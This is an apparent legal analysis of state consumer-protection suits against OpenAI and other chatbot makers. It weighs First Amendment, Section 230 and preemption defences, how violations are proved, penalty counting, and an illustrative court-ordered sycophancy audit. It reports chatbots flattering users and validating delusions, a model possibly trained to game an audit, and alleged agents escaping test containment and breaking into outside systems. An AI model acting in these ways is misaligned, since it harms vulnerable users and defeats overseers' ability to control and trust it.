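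If OpenAI promoted ChatGPT by falsely claiming that teen accounts never receive instructions for self-harm, the First Amendment would not protect that claim. The same should be true if the claim appeared in an app-store listing, and probably if it appeared on a help page that parents read before deciding whether to let their child use ChatGPT.

It is less clear whether a chatbot's own replies are commercial speech. When ChatGPT told Allan Brooks that he needed a subscription to develop his imaginary discovery, it came close to a sales pitch. A reply such as "I missed you" does not openly propose a sale. Outside advertising, a statement does not lose protection merely because it is false. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that made it a crime to lie about receiving military medals, although the justices accepted that government can punish fraud. Texas's claim that ChatGPT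 falsely says it has emotions would be easier to defend against a free-speech challenge if the state could show that those statements led people to pay.

Courts also generally let states require businesses to include factual, uncontroversial information in their advertising, and a notice that the user is talking to an AI should usually qualify. A mental-health warning is more open to challenge. The technology trade group NetChoice argues that Minnesota's mental-health warnings for social media would turn companies into "mouthpieces" for the state, according to Law360's *Minn. Social Media Mandate Muzzles Sites, Says Tech Group*. A notice that chatbots cause loneliness would face the same objection, and it would be hard to call uncontroversial because the research is mixed.

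### Ordering a model to be less agreeable

If a court found ChatGPT's sycophancy unfair and ordered OpenAI to reduce it, the court would have to check compliance by reading the chatbot's answers and deciding which ones agreed with users too much. That looks like regulating speech because of its content, even if the state calls sycophancy a defect.

The evidence might not be strong enough to justify such an order. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. The state had studies that linked the games to aggression, but the Court wanted proof that the games caused it. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues did test causation, but they measured only people's attitudes and stated intentions, not serious injuries.

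Another concern is that government could use this power to control political speech. In Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, a critic named Branum warns that if chatbot output had no First Amendment protection, government could require chatbots to recognise only two genders. This is plausible, because in July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, invoked the state's consumer-protection law against Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta, complaining that chatbots had ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. The First Amendment is an important limit on UDAP law if an attorney general can treat an unwelcome political opinion as a deceptive product.

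The state's best reply relies on Barrett's question. If OpenAI says it never intended ChatGPT to be sycophantic, it will have trouble claiming that the flattery was its own expression.

A ruling on social media supports this reply. In August 2026 a federal judge refused to block a California law that restricts personalised feeds for minors. *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judge compared such feeds to a "mirror" of users' own interests. According to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*, the judge told Meta, Google and TikTok that algorithms predicting what people will find interesting are not protected speech. The majority in *Moody* had left open how the First Amendment applies to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour.

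An order against sycophancy would change the words of a chatbot's answers, whereas California's law lets children search for the same posts. The two differ in this way even though a sycophantic chatbot also reflects its user. The order would also affect adults who want those answers, such as the subscribers who campaigned to get GPT-4o back. These customers could claim a right to read the flattery even if OpenAI had no right to write it.

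A state would therefore be safer asking a court to change how OpenAI develops its models. The court could order the company to test for sycophancy before each release and tell users the results, without deciding how any answer should read. OpenAI could still object that the state had chosen which ideas to test for, but the order would let the company decide what to do about the results.

### Section 230 and the missing third party

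Congress passed Section 230 in 1996, the year after a New York court held that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's post because it moderated its message boards. The law says that no provider of an interactive computer service shall be treated as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider". A chatbot company's argument would be:

1. It provides an interactive computer service.
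2. The state's claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of harmful text.
3. Another information content provider supplied that text.

The third premise is the weakest. The statute defines an information content provider as anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information. If someone writes a dangerous diet and posts it on Facebook, that person is the provider. But no third party wrote the dangerous diet that ChatGPT composes for a user, even though the training data came from millions of web pages written by other people.

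The company can point out that when a chatbot accurately quotes a web page, the page's author is another provider of the quoted words. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected Google when it displayed short extracts from websites in its search results, even though Google had joined them in a way that gave a false impression of a man's criminal record. A chatbot that summarises search results falls somewhere between Google's extracts and a chatbot that writes its own advice. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested in a non-binding remark at a 2023 hearing that AI-generated text goes beyond selecting or organising other people's content and so would not be protected.

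A company could also argue that the user is the other provider. OpenAI made a related argument when the radio host Mark Walters sued it for defamation after ChatGPT falsely linked him to embezzlement. According to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI* (2024), OpenAI called ChatGPT a "private drafting tool" and cited terms of use that give users rights to the output and make them responsible for it. A Georgia court refused to dismiss the case in January 2024. It ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because ChatGPT had displayed warnings that it could be wrong, but it did not base the decision on Section 230.

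The argument that users create the output is stronger for some requests than for others. A user who dictates a libellous letter and asks ChatGPT to correct the spelling has supplied the harmful content, but a user who asks whether their neighbours are poisoning them has not supplied a reply confirming it. Character.AI's argument is slightly stronger because users write the descriptions of many characters, but the company's model still writes the replies. Character Technologies did not raise Section 230 when it asked Conway to dismiss Garcia's suit.

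This defence is also in tension with the First Amendment one. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 230 did not protect TikTok's recommendations in a suit over the death of a ten-year-old girl, who had attempted a choking "challenge" that the app recommended. The court reasoned from *Moody* that if the recommendations are TikTok's own expression, they are not information from someone else. Similarly, a chatbot company that describes its model's answers as its own speech undermines any claim that another provider supplied them. The company can reduce the tension by relying on its users' right to receive speech, as Character Technologies did.

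### What the social media rulings add

Because a feed mostly contains other people's posts, states suing social media companies try to avoid Section 230 by arguing that their claims concern the product's design and the company's own statements about it, rather than the company's role as a publisher of those posts.

*Commonwealth vs. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), decided by the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court, is the most authoritative state ruling discussed here. The state alleged that Meta unfairly designed Instagram to induce compulsive use by children and deceived the public about its safety. The court unanimously let the case proceed. Law360's *Massachusetts High Court Rejects Section 230 Defense In Instagram Addiction Suit* (2026) explains that the court attributed the alleged harm to the platform's design, not to the content of the information published there. As Volokh (2026) points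 out in *Massachusetts High Court*, the court did not decide whether Meta had broken the law or had a First Amendment defence. Massachusetts later joined the multistate settlement with Meta, so its courts will probably not answer those questions in this case.

Trial judges have ruled similarly. In February 2026 a California judge tentatively rejected TikTok's Section 230 defence to the state's suit (Bloomberg Law's *California's TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (2026)). A Kentucky judge let the state sue TikTok under Kentucky's Consumer Protection Act, which the state is also using against Character.AI. State AG Report's *TikTok Can't Scroll Past Kentucky's Lawsuit* lists the challenged features as algorithmic recommendations, infinite scrolling, autoplay and push notifications. Kentucky also says TikTok misled parents about how well its safety and screen-time tools work.

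The Kentucky judge rejected the Section 230 defence because the state's theory "does not depend upon the contents of any particular video or post", as quoted by Net Influencer. The judge also distinguished the case from *Moody*, which concerned laws about moderating content.

Critics think these rulings leave too little of Section 230. Goldman's *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn't Need to Repeal Section 230* argues that the Massachusetts decision severely limits the law in that state and may have eliminated it there. His concern is understandable, because a feed needs content to keep users scrolling, and almost any complaint about posts can mention the system that displayed them. Mass Law Blog sees a less drastic change, concluding that courts still bar claims based on content but increasingly allow those based on design.

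A state suing a chatbot company may not need this distinction to defeat a Section 230 defense, because the company's own model generated the text. The state may still need it to defeat a First Amendment defense, and the social media rulings are less helpful there. Kentucky could describe what was wrong with autoplay without mentioning any video, but a state that objects to sycophancy or encouragement of self-harm has to discuss the chatbot's output. OpenAI may therefore have a stronger First Amendment defense than TikTok, even though its Section 230 defense is weaker.

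### Federal preemption

The third defence would apply to the whole state case, whether it concerned advertisements, settings or answers:

1. Federal law overrides conflicting state law.
2. The federal government has adopted a policy of light, uniform regulation of AI.
3. State suits that force companies to redesign chatbots obstruct that policy.

This argument fails unless the policy in the second premise has the force of law. Congress can displace state law by statute, and an agency can do so by rule if Congress has authorized it, but a president cannot do so simply by announcing a policy.

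Congress has several times considered a statute to block enforcement of state AI laws. In May 2025 the House passed a bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing those laws, with some exceptions. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the moratorium. Bloomberg Government reports that 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress in November opposing a moratorium. In December, Congress left one out of its annual defence bill.

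President Trump then signed an executive order on December 11, 2025. In it he directed:

- the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court
- the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considers onerous, and to withhold some broadband funding from states that have them
- the FTC to explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that require AI models to alter truthful output
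- the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models
- his advisers to propose a federal law that would override conflicting state AI laws, but not otherwise lawful ones on child safety.

The Justice Department set up its task force in January 2026. The White House published its legislative recommendations in March, and Rinkerman quotes their aim of preventing "a fragmented patchwork of state regulations". The recommendations would let states keep enforcing general laws that protect children and consumers and prevent fraud, but would stop them from penalising AI developers when third parties use their models unlawfully. That limit could undermine Florida's claims about the university shooting.

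The part of the order that concerns the FTC is the closest to consumer-protection law, but an FTC policy statement would not by itself displace state law. Its premise, that state laws require companies to alter truthful output, also fits these cases badly, because a state that objects to a false safety claim or a flattering falsehood is not requiring that.

No general preemption bill appears to have become law by early December 2026. Any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

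### Why general laws are harder to displace

Congress could easily preempt AI-specific state statutes by naming a subject, such as safety testing of AI models, and forbidding states to regulate it. UDAP laws are harder to preempt because they apply to many kinds of businesses, including car dealers, dentists and software companies. Preempting them entirely would also protect ordinary swindlers, so Congress would have to define which uses of these laws count as AI regulation.

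In 2008, the Supreme Court let smokers sue cigarette companies under Maine's UDAP law for allegedly misrepresenting "light" cigarettes as less harmful. A federal statute barred states from imposing requirements "based on smoking and health" on cigarette advertising, but the Court reasoned that Maine's law imposed a general duty not to deceive rather than a rule about smoking. The same reasoning would apply to a UDAP suit against OpenAI if Congress displaced only laws that specifically regulate AI.

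Federal law can preempt even general state laws. The federal law that deregulated airlines bars state laws "relating to" their rates, routes or services. In 1992 the Supreme Court held that this wording stopped state attorneys general from using their consumer-protection laws against misleading fare advertisements. If Congress barred every state law "relating to" AI models, courts could reach a similar result.

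An exemption for general laws might not fully protect the states either. One draft of the 2025 moratorium exempted laws on unfair or deceptive practices, but only if they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. A company could have argued that a court-ordered redesign of its chatbot was such a burden, but it would have had a much harder time making that argument against a claim that it had lied in an advertisement.

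A narrower preemption dispute may still arise in Florida. The federal judge who sent the state's case against OpenAI back to state court decided only which court should hear it. OpenAI can still argue in state court that COPPA, which bars inconsistent state rules, displaces the part of Florida's claim about children's data. But in a 2022 case against Google, a federal appeals court held that COPPA does not displace state-law claims based on conduct it already forbids.

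### Design or content? Four examples

Conway drew a version of the distinction between design and content in *Garcia*, treating Character.AI as a product for claims about defects in the app, such as failing to confirm users' ages, but not for claims about ideas or expressions within it. A useful test is whether an investigator could identify the violation without reading the conversation. Goldman rejects the distinction, arguing that an app's design is part of its developer's expression and that nobody can discuss a defect without discussing what the app does. His argument is stronger for some features than for others.

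A state might require ChatGPT to stop after two hours unless a parent allows more. An investigator could check compliance with only a clock, so this is plainly a rule about design. Section 230 should not matter much, because the state's complaint does not depend on anyone else's content. The First Amendment could still be an obstacle, because a time limit restricts access to lawful speech. In February 2026, a federal judge temporarily blocked a Virginia law that set a default limit of one hour a day on social media for under-16s, after finding that NetChoice was likely to win its First Amendment challenge (Kalau, 2026, *A federal judge temporarily blocked enforcement of Virginia's one-hour default limit*).

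Meta agreed to a default two-hour limit in its settlement with the states. A company can accept a restriction that a state might be unable to impose, which is one reason attorneys general may prefer settlements. A break reminder that users can dismiss would be easier to defend than a timer that cuts them off, although a company could object to the reminder's wording.

**A notification.** If ChatGPT sends a teenager a message at 2 a.m., the state can object to the timing regardless of the content. The Kentucky judge allowed a similar claim about TikTok's push notifications. If the message reads "I'm lonely without you", the content also matters, but it may help the state. An unprompted message sent to bring a customer back to a product is close to advertising, so a court might treat a false emotional appeal in it as misleading commercial speech. This is probably the easiest of the four examples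 for a state to win, if it can prove injury or deception.

A state has to read a chatbot's answers to identify flattery. It can point to the company's design decision to reward users' approval in training, but it objects to that decision because of what the chatbot then wrote. A federal judge in Illinois rejected this kind of argument in *Angelilli v. Activision*, a suit over the allegedly addictive game Roblox. Goldman quotes the judge's view that First Amendment protections "do not disappear simply because expression is impactful". The state would have a better chance asking the company to test for sycophancy and let users choose a franker version than asking for a ban on excessive praise.

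The California murder-suicide case concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself in August 2025. One of the suits alleges that ChatGPT validated his delusion that she was spying on him (The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). Section 230 is a poor defence to that allegation because ChatGPT itself generated the answers. The First Amendment is a much better defence because the alleged harm came from the content of the answers.

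Courts have reached different results in cases about human speakers. In 1991 a federal appeals court held that a publisher was not liable to readers who had relied on its encyclopedia of mushrooms and eaten poisonous ones. In 2014 Minnesota's supreme court struck down a ban on encouraging suicide but upheld a ban on assisting it. Massachusetts' highest court, by contrast, upheld the manslaughter conviction of Michelle Carter, who had pressed her boyfriend to go through with his suicide.

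A chatbot's answer is more personal than a mushroom book because it responds to someone who may have just described symptoms of psychosis. But telling a man that his mother is spying on him is different from urging him to kill her. A state that tried to punish every affirmation of a false belief would have to punish chatbots for affirming religious beliefs, conspiracy theories and bad business plans. A state would have a safer case if it could show that OpenAI knew its safeguards failed with delusional users and advertised them as reliable anyway.

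## Proof, penalties and court-ordered changes to a chatbot

A state that overcomes the federal defences must still prove its allegations, usually by showing that they are more likely than not true. It must then request an order precise enough for a judge to enforce. Both tasks are harder with a chatbot than with an advertisement, because the model can answer the same question differently each time and the company may replace it before trial.

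### What the evidence can show

| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Internal messages | Staff knew of a danger | The warning may not have reached anyone who could act on it |
| Launch reviews | Who approved a release, and which test results they had seen | Minutes often leave out the reasons |
| Experiments on users | How a feature changed people's behaviour | A short experiment can miss slow harm |
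| Training records | Which signals the company rewarded | A reward doesn't show what the model learned from it |
| Chat logs | What the chatbot wrote to real people | Logs chosen for a lawsuit are rarely typical |
| Expert tests | How often the chatbot fails under fixed conditions | Simulated users may not behave like real ones |

The most valuable evidence is often an experiment the company ran on its own users. If OpenAI gave a new model to a random half of a large group of users and kept the old one for the rest, a clear difference in behaviour between the two groups probably came from the model. A launch review could show who saw that result and approved the release anyway. Without the review, OpenAI could say that nobody in charge knew about the experiment.

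Florida filed its complaint without many internal files, and its evidence is uneven. The Florida Attorney General's Office quotes diary entries in which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, considered turning the non-profit into a business. The entries date from around 2017, five years before ChatGPT's release, so they may show an interest in money but not knowledge that a chatbot was hurting people. Florida also cites a study by the BBC and other broadcasters in which about 45% of AI assistants' answers about the news had significant problems. That study covered four assistants, and Google's Gemini did far worse than the rest, so Florida needs the figure for ChatGPT alone to prove that ChatGPT is unreliable.

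Chat logs can be much better evidence if a state gets a random sample of them. In 2025, a federal magistrate judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. In a sample of that size, even a failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations should appear about 200 times.

Experts also need access to old models. OpenAI no longer offers GPT-4o in ChatGPT, so a state that wants to test it needs OpenAI to preserve the model, its system instructions and its settings. The Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) reports that fifteen attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve relevant data and protect whistleblowers after the Hugging Face break-in.

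Old evidence may support a penalty but not an injunction, which is meant to prevent future violations. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI* (2026) points out that everything alleged in the October suits may have happened before OpenAI introduced its version for teenagers in August. A state that wants changes to the current product should therefore test it. The states can start from an October report by the advocacy group Common Sense Media, which reported that some of the new protections did not work as intended.

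### A general risk and a single death

Proving that a design tends to injure people is different from proving that it killed a particular person. Suppose there are two similar groups of ten million users. In one year, 1,000 people die by suicide in the group with an older model, and 1,500 in the group with a newer, more agreeable model. If nothing else differs between the groups, the newer model probably accounts for 500 deaths.

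But nobody can tell from these figures which 500 of the 1,500 people who died would have lived with the older model. For any one of the 1,500, the chance is one in three. A family suing over one death normally has to show that the product more likely than not caused it, so they would also need evidence about that person, such as their medical history and what the chatbot wrote in their last conversations. The state could use the same figures to show substantial injury without identifying any victim. No published study provides figures like these for any chatbot, though, so the state would have to look for them in the company's own records.

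A state does not have to prove injury to win a deception claim, so causation matters in these claims mainly if the state also seeks restitution or money to treat those harmed.

### Counting violations

Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. The maximum depends almost entirely on what the court counts:

| What counts as one violation | Assumed number | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
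| Each false advertisement | 50 | $500,000 |
| Each day the advertisements ran | 365 | $3.65 million |
| Each user who saw one | 1,000,000 | $10 billion |

Counting advertisements treats a claim seen by ten people the same as one seen by ten million. Counting users reflects how far the claim spread, but it can produce a total penalty that has little to do with how much anyone lost. In a 1973 case about door-to-door encyclopaedia sellers, California's supreme court counted the customers who heard the false sales pitch, not the separate lies in it. By that method, a user who saw twelve misleading statements about ChatGPT would count as one violation.

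New Mexico's $375 million award against Meta also came from counting people, with 75,000 violations at the state's maximum of $5,000 each. The state had requested $2 billion, which would have required 400,000 violations. Oregon's demand for $2.035 billion from OpenAI equals 81,400 violations at that state's $25,000 maximum.

The maximum penalties sought in the October suits vary widely. Radar Digital's *Eight U.S. states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT risks* (2026) reports that Iowa is seeking up to $40,000 per violation, Idaho $5,000, and Nebraska $50,000 under its law on designing online services for children. Texas is seeking $10,000, according to WBAP's *Paxton Sues OpenAI And Sam Altman Over Suicide Claims* (2026).

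A state with a high cap per violation may still collect a low total. Under Iowa's statute, repeating the same conduct to more than one person does not by itself create separate violations. If one false claim reached 100,000 people in each state, Iowa might collect only $40,000, while Idaho could seek $500 million if its court counted each person as a separate violation. Iowa would therefore do better to identify many different false claims than to emphasise how many people saw each one.

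### How courts limit the total

A judge can reduce a penalty by choosing an amount well below the cap, by rejecting some of the violations, or by finding the total unconstitutional. California's case against Johnson & Johnson over its pelvic mesh implants involved the first two. The trial judge counted 275,195 violations of two consumer-protection laws and set the penalty at $1,250 per violation, half the maximum, for a total of about $344 million. In 2022 an appeals court cut this to $302 million because the state had not shown what sales staff said in some of their conversations with doctors.

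The same problem could arise with ChatGPT. A state that counts a million users should be able to show that they saw the misleading claim, or at least reliably estimate how many did. It could support its count with records of who opened an app-store page. Many people sign up without reading anything about safety, so the total number of accounts would not help.

In 2015, South Carolina's highest court made a larger cut, from $327 million to $124 million, in the penalty against a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary over its marketing of an antipsychotic drug. The trial judge had reached the original total partly by counting more than 500,000 sample boxes.

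The Eighth Amendment, which forbids excessive fines, also limits penalties. The US Supreme Court held in 1998 that a fine is unconstitutional if it is grossly disproportionate to the seriousness of the offence, and confirmed in 2019 that the ban on excessive fines applies to the states. There is no fixed ratio. A $10 billion penalty would be easier to defend for concealing a danger that killed people than for exaggerating how well ChatGPT does taxes.

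The most a company could owe in theory is a poor predictor of what it will pay. According to TechRadar's *Meta settles its alleged social media harm case for $18B*, Meta faced a potential bill of $1.4 trillion before it settled for about $18 billion, or 1.3% of that. But the threat of a huge award can still push a company to settle a weak claim.

A state also has reason not to bankrupt the company it wants to change. The blog post *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) counts about 80 injury and state suits against OpenAI and argues that lawyers should already be considering a bankruptcy. That is speculative, but in a bankruptcy the states would compete with other creditors, as Kentucky may have to do in Character.AI's bankruptcy.

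### Which orders a court can check

A company that disobeys an injunction can be in contempt of court, but only if the order made clear what it had to do. Some possible orders are much clearer than others:

| Order | How to check compliance | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a false claim | Read the advertisement, app-store page or help page | Whether the new wording also misleads |
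| Add a warning | Look for the required words in the required place | Whether anyone reads or understands it |
| Set a default time limit | Time a new account | Whether users switch it off or open another account |
| Verify age | Measure how often the system makes mistakes | How many errors are acceptable |
| Separate revenue goals from safety decisions | Read bonus plans, job descriptions and minutes | Whether revenue still influences decisions informally |
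| Reduce sycophancy | Test the model's answers | What to count, and how much is too much |

The easiest orders to check are not always the most useful. An investigator can quickly confirm that a warning is on the screen, but the warning might not change what any user believes. The court could instead require a result, such as a survey showing that most new users understand the warning. The state would learn much more from this, but the company would risk being held in contempt for something it doesn't fully control.

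The December 2025 letter from the attorneys general demanded in general terms that revenue be separated from safety, but a court order would need to be specific. A court could forbid OpenAI to base safety staff's pay on user growth and require a named official outside the product team to approve each release in writing. These steps would not guarantee good decisions, but they would create a record, and an executive who overruled the official would have to do so openly.

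### A workable order on sycophancy

An order to "reduce sycophancy" would be too vague to enforce. An invented alternative, with illustrative numbers, might have these terms:

1. The auditor writes 2,000 pairs of conversations about facts, money, health, quarrels and delusional beliefs. The two conversations in each pair contain the same facts, but the user hopes for opposite answers. A quarter of the pairs last at least 30 turns.
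2. The chatbot fails a pair if it endorses both of the incompatible answers. It may fail no more than 10% of the pairs, and no more than two percentage points above the previous version's rate.
3. In another 2,000 conversations, the user states something true. The share in which the chatbot wrongly disputes it may not rise by more than one point.
4. The court appoints an auditor with no other business with OpenAI. OpenAI pays the auditor's costs but does not see the test conversations.
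5. The auditor tests the ordinary ChatGPT app through accounts that OpenAI cannot identify, with memory on and off.
6. OpenAI has the auditor retest the chatbot before releasing a new model or changing how it trains or instructs the current one. It may release an urgent safety fix first and have it tested within seven days.
7. If a version fails after release, OpenAI has 14 days to correct it or restore one that passed.
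8. The order ends after five years unless the state shows that it is still needed.

With 2,000 pairs, a measured failure rate of 10% has a margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points. With 200 pairs, the margin would be about four points, so a chatbot could pass or fail by luck. Even with 2,000, the order should state how to treat a result close to the limit, for example by requiring a second test.

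The 10% limit is harder to justify. A judge should base it on evidence of how OpenAI's better versions, or competing chatbots, score on the same test. In the SPINE test, even the most resistant model gave in to a false belief within five turns in a quarter of conversations. If the auditor's conversations proved as difficult, a 10% limit would keep every current chatbot off the market. The court could then start with the requirement that the chatbot not get worse, and lower the limit each year.

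This order would face a First Amendment challenge because it governs what the chatbot writes. Requiring only the audit, without a pass mark, would reduce that risk.

### How the order could fail

OpenAI could train the model on thousands of conversations that resemble the auditor's. The chatbot might then stop endorsing both sides of a quarrel but still tell users that their poems are brilliant. Volkswagen did something comparable with its diesel cars, using software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they were running. Secret tests in the ordinary app make it harder to game the audit, but the auditor would also need to replace many of the conversations each year and look for kinds of flattery the test does not cover.

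The chatbot might also become too disagreeable. Suppose 1,000 users each tell it something they believe, and 900 are right and 100 are wrong. Cutting the rate at which it confirms false beliefs from 20% to 10% helps ten people. If the same training makes it wrongly dispute 2% of the true beliefs, it misleads or irritates 18 others. The order's one-point limit would reduce that number to nine. A court would still have to consider how serious the mistakes are, since confirming one person's belief that their family is poisoning them could do more harm than wrongly disputing many people's beliefs about geography.

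Later updates could undo the improvement. A change meant to make the chatbot funnier or better at using memory might also make it more sycophantic, as OpenAI's April 2025 update showed. Retesting should catch this, but auditing every small change would delay useful fixes, and exempting minor changes would tempt the company to call everything minor. The order could require a quick automated test for each change and a full audit only for new models and changes that fail the quick test.

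The test will eventually become outdated. Conversations typed in 2026 may reveal little about a chatbot that people mostly talk to aloud, or that acts for them without asking. The auditor would need the court's permission to revise the test, and OpenAI should have a chance to object if the revision makes the limit stricter.

### The orders sought in October 2026

The eight states want courts to order changes to how ChatGPT works and to award civil penalties and damages. They allege a public nuisance as well as violations of their consumer-protection laws (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*). The requests differ by state, and Radar Digital gives details for three states.

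Iowa wants OpenAI to reimburse consumers and delete all the data it collected from Iowans before a ruling. Before collecting sensitive data, OpenAI would have to check users' ages, explain how it uses the data and obtain informed consent. Iowa also wants OpenAI to suspend new tests of advanced models until outside experts have verified its safeguards.

Idaho's request is similar but somewhat more precise. It would bar OpenAI from deploying advanced models, or continuing to test them, outside secure environments that an independent party had verified. It would also require OpenAI to report incidents in which an AI system evaded its controls or gained unauthorised access. Nebraska's claims concern age checks, parental controls and limits on potentially harmful features.

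Iowa's request to delete data needs careful timing because the conversations may be evidence in other states' cases. Iowa also led the group that told OpenAI in August to preserve its records. A court could order OpenAI to remove the data from its ordinary systems immediately, keep a sealed copy for the litigation, and destroy that copy when the cases end.

Florida's June complaint contains some of the easiest requests to enforce. The state wants OpenAI to stop misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks and to warn users about them, according to OpenClassActions' *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT*. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that Florida also wants the company to give up profits. That request would be much harder to enforce, because the state would have to estimate how much of a subscription's price OpenAI earned through deception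 rather than through legitimate uses such as help with writing software.

### Can a consumer law restrict self-improving models?

Some of the October suits go much further. According to Xinhua, they would bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless the company can show that the models are aligned with human values.

A UDAP law gives limited support for ordering OpenAI to stop its research on experimental models. If OpenAI falsely told customers that it tested these models under strict control, a court could order it to stop making the claim or to make the claim true. The California Attorney General alleges this kind of deception and says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But stopping the research altogether would be an unusually broad remedy for a false statement about it.

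Unfairness is a more direct route. OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems, and those organisations could not have avoided the harm by declining to use ChatGPT. A state could argue that testing such agents without adequate containment is likely to cause substantial injury. OpenAI would reply that many UDAP laws cover only conduct in trade or commerce, and that an internal experiment involves no sale. The state could answer that the experiments are part of developing a commercial product, but a court might think this stretches a law about consumer sales too far. Public nuisance law fits better because it does not depend on a sale.

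Even if a court accepts either theory, the injury it can cite came from badly contained agents. That injury justifies an order about containment, such as the one Idaho wants, but does not show that self-improvement caused the break-ins.

The proposed order would also be very hard to apply. A model that rewrites its own code would clearly count as self-improving, but so might one that helps engineers write training software for its successor. There is no accepted test for alignment with human values, and people disagree about what those values are, so OpenAI would not know what evidence would lift the ban. A court could enforce a narrower order that required OpenAI to keep experimental agents off the public internet, have outsiders try to break the containment, and report every escape within a set number of hours.

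If the real concern is that self-improving AI could endanger everyone, a legislature is better placed than a state court to set the rules. A legislature can hear from many experts and regulate every developer, while a court in a consumer case has only two parties and a limited record.

### Lawyers paid from the winnings

Iowa's attorney general sought outside help well before the state sued. In *Retention of Special Counsel* (2026), a letter dated April 29, the Iowa Attorney General's Office asked for permission to hire the law firm Kibler Fowler & Cave to investigate OpenAI and possibly sue it. The office recommended a contingent fee, which the firm would earn only if the state recovered money.

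The letter gives practical reasons. The case would require many depositions and expert reports, and would involve claims that no court had yet decided. The office also said that a competitive selection process was not feasible, citing only the "unique circumstances".

Critics of giving law firms a share of the money they recover for a state say that a lawyer using the state's power should not have a personal stake in the result. The stake could also distort the remedy, because the firm earns more from a $500 million payment than from a $50 million payment and a much safer chatbot. This is a serious problem when the most valuable result may be a design change.

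However, a state without outside lawyers might be unable to sue a company of OpenAI's size, and if it did sue and lost, taxpayers would bear the cost. Courts have often allowed contingent fees if government lawyers stay in charge. California's supreme court allowed them in the lead-paint litigation in 2010, on condition that public lawyers kept control of important decisions, including any settlement. Florida caps the total fee in such contracts at $50 million.

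A state's formal control of a case may mean little if only one or two of its lawyers supervise a large private team. Since the eight October suits share counsel and much of their text, a judge could reasonably ask who decided what each state would request. States could reduce the conflict by publishing the contract, leaving settlement talks to their own staff, and paying for work on design changes by the hour.

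### Conflicting orders and political motives

Bernard and Hendrix counted nine state courts with similar claims against OpenAI in mid-October, and Texas and Oregon have sued since then. Different orders from these courts do not always conflict. OpenAI could block minors in Texas and offer a teenage version in Oregon, much as online services already vary their settings by location. Training is harder to vary by state. If Iowa limited how often a model could agree with users and Montana limited how often it could disagree, OpenAI might have to maintain separate models or use one that meets both limits everywhere.

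The US Supreme Court has put some limits on a state's power over conduct elsewhere. In a 1996 case about a repainted BMW, it held that Alabama could not punish a company in order to change what it lawfully did in other states. But in 2023 it upheld California's rules on pork sold there, even though they affected farmers across the country. By analogy, Idaho has a strong case for setting conditions on ChatGPT as Idahoans use it, and a weaker one for stopping an experiment in a California data centre. Judges could also reduce conflicts by accepting another state's audit as proof of compliance.

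*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports a related complaint from OpenAI, whose spokesperson said the state was singling out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. A violation is still unlawful if competitors commit it too, and OpenAI is a sensible place to start because ChatGPT has, by the states' account, nearly half of the US chatbot market. But an order against OpenAI alone could send users to a less careful competitor. Four non-profits took a wider approach in November, suing five AI developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, under California's unfair competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites incidents involving several companies' agents.

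Politics may have influenced who sued and when. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* points out that seven of the eight attorneys general in the October suits are Republicans. The Texas attorney general was also running for the Senate. But Democrats brought the suits in California and Oregon, and another Democrat served the 42-state subpoena.

A politically motivated claim can still be true, and OpenAI can defeat a claim brought for publicity by showing that it did not mislead or injure anyone. But winning after years of litigation is expensive, so companies sometimes need protection earlier. In 2025 a federal appeals court upheld an order blocking Texas's consumer-protection investigation of Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog, because the investigation was probably retaliation for its reporting on Musk's social network, X. To block an investigation this way, OpenAI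 would need similar evidence of retaliation for something it had a right to say.
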